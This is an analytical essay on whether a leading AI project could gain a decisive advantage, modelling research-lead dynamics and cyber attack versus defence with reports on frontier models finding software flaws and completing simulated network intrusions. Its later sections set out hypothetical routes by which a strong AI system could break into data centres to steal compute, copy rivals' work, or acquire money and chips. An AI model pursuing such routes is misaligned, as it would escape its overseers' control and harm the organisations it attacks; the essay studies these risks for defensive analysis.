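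He pictures two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Projects that keep all their discoveries secret behave like this. If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas are its own and 90 percent are public, most of the acceleration comes from the public ideas, which act like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly, and because both are going much faster, the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

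Suppose the leader is a year ahead when progress becomes thirty times as fast. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader stays a year ahead, and a year now brings as much progress as thirty years did before. If the whole speed-up comes from public discoveries, the leader's advantage is still only one year of progress at the old rate, which its rivals can now make in about 12 days.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that wide sharing of progress works strongly against a decisive advantage. He had originally assumed that d in the equation grows with the overall pace of progress while copying stays slow. In his correction, everyone shares most of the extra progress, so d hardly grows.

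A shared AI programming tool, however, is more like a better engine in both cars than like the wind. It adds more speed to the car that was already faster, whereas public discoveries push both cars forward by the same amount. Kokotajlo's correction therefore supports the diffusion argument less if companies share only their tools than if they also share the discoveries they make with those tools.

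The correction also leaves open how to measure a decisive advantage. A commenter asked whether it should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might, calling his model "a bit janky". The lead in ideas seems the better measure, because a twelve-day lag in a takeoff could be dangerous or trivial depending on what the leader gains in that time.

Another commenter argued that if technology speeds up while leaking and spying don't, hoarding it becomes easier than in earlier periods of growth. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress. He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain such an advantage. Kokotajlo said Christiano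 accepted that a major nation could pull ahead this way, but not that a corporation could.

A model that represents capability as a single number cannot show that projects may choose to develop different abilities. One project could be far ahead in an important field while trailing in the rest. The lead in AI research matters most here because it helps progress in all the other fields, but a rival that is behind in research may still be ahead in robotics or cyber defence.

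### A programming assistant that nobody else has

*Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, a 2022 post named after GitHub's early AI assistant for completing lines of code, makes the argument for a private tool. It treats the laboratory's staff and their assistant as one self-improving system in which people stay involved throughout. A better assistant makes the staff more productive, so they build the next assistant sooner.

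In one scenario, the laboratory keeps each new version of its programming assistant to itself. Its lead of a couple of months grows because competitors have only the public tools. Outsiders see nothing for a few months, and then the laboratory announces a system far beyond any competitor's. In the other scenario, the laboratory releases the assistant, or others build an equivalent within months, and many companies speed up together.

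The post illustrates the loop with an assistant that correctly completes 1 percent of lines. If this makes developers 1 percent more productive, the next version arrives slightly sooner and completes about 2 percent. To describe such compounding, the leader's extra growth must itself depend on the lead. Let b be the extra growth per year that each unit of x gives the leader, because its tools are better than its rivals':

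dx/dt = d + b × x − c × x

The lead settles at e^(d/(c − b)) if copying is faster than compounding (c > b), and never settles if compounding is faster (b > c). The table uses d = 1 and c = 2.

| Compounding b | Lead settles at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 1.5 | 7.4 times |
| 1.9 | 22,000 times |
| 2 or more | No limit |

The post's private scenario assumes a high b and a low c, while its public scenario assumes a higher c. The diffusion argument holds only if copying (c) stays well above b. When b and c are close, a small change in either makes a very large difference, which may be why people with similar views about AI can disagree so strongly about takeoff.

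Several readers doubted that the loop would compound. One noted that each version has to take less than 1 percent more work to develop than the last, but programmers usually find each further gain harder. Another asked why the same argument wouldn't apply to compilers. A third argued that slow people would limit the system's speed, however fast its machines were. This reader also thought early help from AI was evidence for a gradual takeoff, because it shows that AI can speed up research without first crossing some threshold.

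The post's author replied that wider use gives the assistant more data to learn from, and that success attracts more public research. But these benefits come mostly from releasing the tool. The author conceded that this is true of public research. It is also true of data, since a private assistant can learn only from the laboratory's own staff. Secrecy lowers c but can also lower b.

The post also predicted that progress would soon slow, because public code was running out and models made too many errors in long programs. Agents that run and fix their own code have since solved much of the problem with errors.

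METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a very rough guess at b today. Suppose capability used to grow tenfold a year, grew a hundredfold in the past year, and better AI tools caused the whole difference. In that case, the tools improved by 4.6 units of x while the laboratory's growth rate rose from 2.3 to 4.6 units a year, so b is about 2.3/4.6, or 0.5. A rival without the newer tools would keep falling further behind only if c were below 0.5, meaning that copying took more than about 17 months to halve x.

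Copying among today's developers is probably faster than that, which fits the fact that no developer's released models have pulled far ahead. The estimate is crude because METR measured benchmark scores, not effective compute. It also describes laboratories where people still make the most important research decisions. As AI takes over those decisions, better tools will speed up more of the work and b should rise. If the leader stops selling its best models at the same time, c will fall.

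## What rivals with slightly weaker tools can still prevent

A large lead in capability gives a decisive advantage only if the leader can use it against rivals who are trying to stop it. How much those rivals can prevent depends on the field. Programming skill helps most directly in computer security. A system that could break into data centres might add other people's chips to its own and so escape the hardware limit. If it could break into a rival laboratory, it might copy the rival's work.

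Defenders who are less skilled than the leader can still prevent this by removing the particular flaws that the leader's system would use, or by noticing the intrusion in time.

### Removing flaws before a stronger system looks for them

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) builds on a 2019 argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe. A program that never changes has a finite number of flaws. If attackers and defenders both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attackers can use theirs. If both search thoroughly, the defenders can find nearly all the flaws first. Cheap AI tools should therefore favour defenders in the end, if defenders use them. But real programs keep changing, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw.

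Suppose a strong system could find N flaws in a program. The defenders' weaker tools find a share s of those flaws, and the defenders repair a share q of what they find:

flaws left for the strong system = N × (1 − s × q)

The table shows how many remain if N is 100.

| Defenders' tools find | All repaired | Half repaired | A tenth repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | 55 | 91 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 75 | 95 |
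| 10 percent | 90 | 95 | 99 |

Good tools do almost nothing to prevent break-ins unless someone repairs the flaws they find. Even if only ten flaws remain, an attacker may still break in, since some attacks need only one. Other attacks need several flaws in sequence, so each repair makes it less likely that the attacker has all the flaws it needs.

The evidence is mixed on how much rivals with slightly weaker tools can prevent. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's programming agent Codex flagged code patterns that matched four of six flaws in the network program dnsmasq that later received official identifiers and repairs. Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla repaired a flaw in the Firefox browser that had been found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six entries against Firefox were then withdrawn, which suggests that several had relied on that flaw.

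But a slightly better model can also find far more flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. If both searches had been equally thorough, s would be below 10 percent, but they probably weren't, so the true share may be much higher. Even after those repairs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

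Defenders can also protect themselves against flaws that their tools can't find. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes Anthropic's proposal to close off code that strangers don't need to reach, which removes the risk from every flaw in that code, known or unknown. After Anthropic reported needlessly exposed code in OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, its developers put about a fifth of the program's code out of reach of users who hadn't logged in. A weaker tool can do this job because it only has to recognise which code doesn't need to be exposed.

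### Two companies' models, a few weeks apart

If only one company's models could carry out a long attack, defenders elsewhere would have little idea what to prepare for. That was the situation for about three weeks in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

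On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack, in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the figure as 3 of 10 and reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the first attack in 7 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models, but the results show that two companies reached this level at nearly the same time.

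The model starts the test with access to a small simulated network. Nobody monitors the network, no security software protects it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Active defenders could make a long attack much harder. If they had a 5 percent chance of noticing each of 32 steps, independently of the others, an intruder would complete all the steps unnoticed only about one time in five. A careful intruder would lower the chance of being noticed at each step, and defenders with good AI tools would raise it. AISI's results don't show how large either effect would be.

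The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which models tried to gain full control of a defended network. Booz Allen, the consulting firm that ran the test, checked their progress against security logs. Only Claude Mythos gained full control. However, the models had no supporting software, and good software of this kind might have changed how the models ranked.

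### What defenders did with early access

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than releasing it to the public. It did this through Project Glasswing, and committed 100 million dollars in usage credits. In June it invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The programme was meant to let defenders search their own software for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. *Axios* judged in early May that this head start was disappearing faster than expected.

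The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports a later count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. The count does not show how many of those flaws the partners repaired.

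According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned a similar head start with GPT-6 Astra by extending access from its small group of testers to approved defenders in its Daybreak programme. The announcement gives figures for Astra's skill at security tasks and for how reliably it refuses harmful requests, but none for what defenders had achieved with it.

Restrictions on these models can hinder defenders too, because many defensive tasks look like attacks and the safeguards sometimes block them. An employee of the security company Illumio told ITPro, in *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, that the people responding to the Hugging Face break-in had been unable to use frontier models. Some security researchers complain that limits on Daybreak's lower tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A laboratory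 defending itself with its own best model doesn't have this problem, so the leader's rivals may have good programming tools and still lack equally good tools for defence.

### Found but not repaired

To fix a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, write a patch to repair it and persuade users to install the patch. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than it has sped up these steps. In May, Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. That is 14 percent, which is close to the worst column of the table.

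Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably made repairs without announcing them. Many were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found it odd that maintainers had patched so few flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

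By November the first reason was much weaker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public record, which listed 37,966 findings and only 217 repairs. In the eight weeks since the previous update, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 repairs.

These numbers probably make the situation look worse than it is. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, had itself traced 442 officially registered flaws to Anthropic, so the record may be missing repairs. Some findings also need no repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and confirming 6 as minor flaws. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in those eight weeks. VulnCheck had warned that others would find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's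 reports waited. If that happened, it is further evidence that different searchers' tools find some of the same flaws.

Owners can repair their own software much faster than outsiders can, because they can decide to make a repair the same day instead of having to convince a volunteer who may have hundreds of other reports to read. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI says people using its Codex Security had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed by late June. AISI used several frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for two weeks, and found and fixed several real faults.

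AI can also write patches, which should reduce the backlog. But reports differ on whether the flaws OpenAI found in Linux, a widely used operating system, have been fixed or only have patches ready. CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI found, including 948 in the Linux kernel (the system's core). TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues, at a cost of 1.2 million dollars. That is cheap, at about 1,300 dollars per patch, but a patch doesn't protect users until the maintainers accept it and the users install it.

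### Organisations that install repairs slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that debates about attack and defence pay too much attention to companies like Google, which spend heavily on security and can adopt new methods quickly. Most organisations have old software, few security staff and other priorities. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

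WannaCry, a malicious program that spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The credit agency Equifax also had a warning and a patch in March 2017. Its staff installed the patch within days but missed one old web application, because the company relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the attackers.

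Neither attack required better tools than the defenders had, since the repair was already available. According to Murphy and Stone, many careless organisations have escaped attack so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI reduces the effort each additional attack takes, so more of these organisations become worth attacking. It can also help attackers exploit a flaw sooner after it becomes public, so even a firm that follows today's best practice might repair it too slowly.

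AI tools could shorten some of these delays. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that they could help staff test updates and work through long lists of repairs. But a hospital or factory may not be able to restart its machines whenever an update arrives. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) says organisations take anywhere from a few days to several months to install patches. If AI progress were ten times as fast as before, a leader would make what used to be ten months of progress while its target took one month to install a patch.

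### Why biology is harder to defend

Chan and colleagues think that threats and defences could both advance at the speed of AI in mostly digital fields. They expect biology to be different. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient.

Suppose designing a vaccine takes three months, and producing and distributing it takes another nine. AI that does the design work ten times as fast cuts the total from twelve months to a little over nine. Giving defenders the same AI as the attacker, or even a better one, can't shorten the nine months of production and distribution. Protection would have to come from preparations such as spare factories and stockpiles, or from keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers.

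Software has an advantage here because a patch is very easy to copy. But when a thousand organisations must each test and install it, distribution can be slow, as it can be with a vaccine. So the claim that digital defence can keep pace with AI is convincing for finding flaws and writing patches, but much less so for old systems that depend on people to update them.

### What a newcomer gains from a well-equipped world

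Common tools and connected machines also help the system that others are defending against. In 1970, an AI that was brilliant at programming would have had few computers to use and hardly any networks for reaching more. Today it could rent chips, build on free software, give routine work to cheaper AI models and contact almost any organisation over the internet. On this view, widely available programming tools make the world easier to take over.

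The tools may also leave defenders with more to protect. Murphy and Stone quote the researcher Andrew Lohn, who predicts that AI will yield "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Because many products share components, one flaw can expose a huge number of machines. For example, Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use.

The objection is right about how much damage a strong system could do. It is less persuasive about the system's lead over its rivals, because they can rent the same chips and use the same free software. Shared components help defenders as well as attackers, since a single patch to wolfSSL can protect every product whose maker passes it on. But the leader keeps an advantage if it can use the same resources better, and an attacker can choose its targets while defenders have to protect everything they own.

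The most valuable targets in a takeoff are large data centres full of AI chips. Their owners are mostly companies that can afford good security staff, repair their own code and use strong AI tools. Tools nearly as good as the leader's should protect these companies better than they protect anyone else, making it hard for the leader to use its programming skill to steal compute. These companies can still be breached, as when attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023. American investigators partly blamed Microsoft's "inadequate" security culture.

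The protection also depends on the tools staying nearly equal. If the leader gained a lead that would once have taken years to build, its system might find many flaws that no rival's tool could. Defenders would then have to rely on measures that work against unknown flaws, such as disabling unnecessary code, isolating important machines and watching for unusual activity.

Organisations that are slow to adopt AI programming tools get little protection from them. Most of these organisations have few AI chips to steal, but a system could steal their private information or money, and with enough money it could rent chips. Security tools nearly as good as the leader's don't help if the leader outbids its rivals for chips and researchers without breaking any rules, because there is no intrusion to stop.
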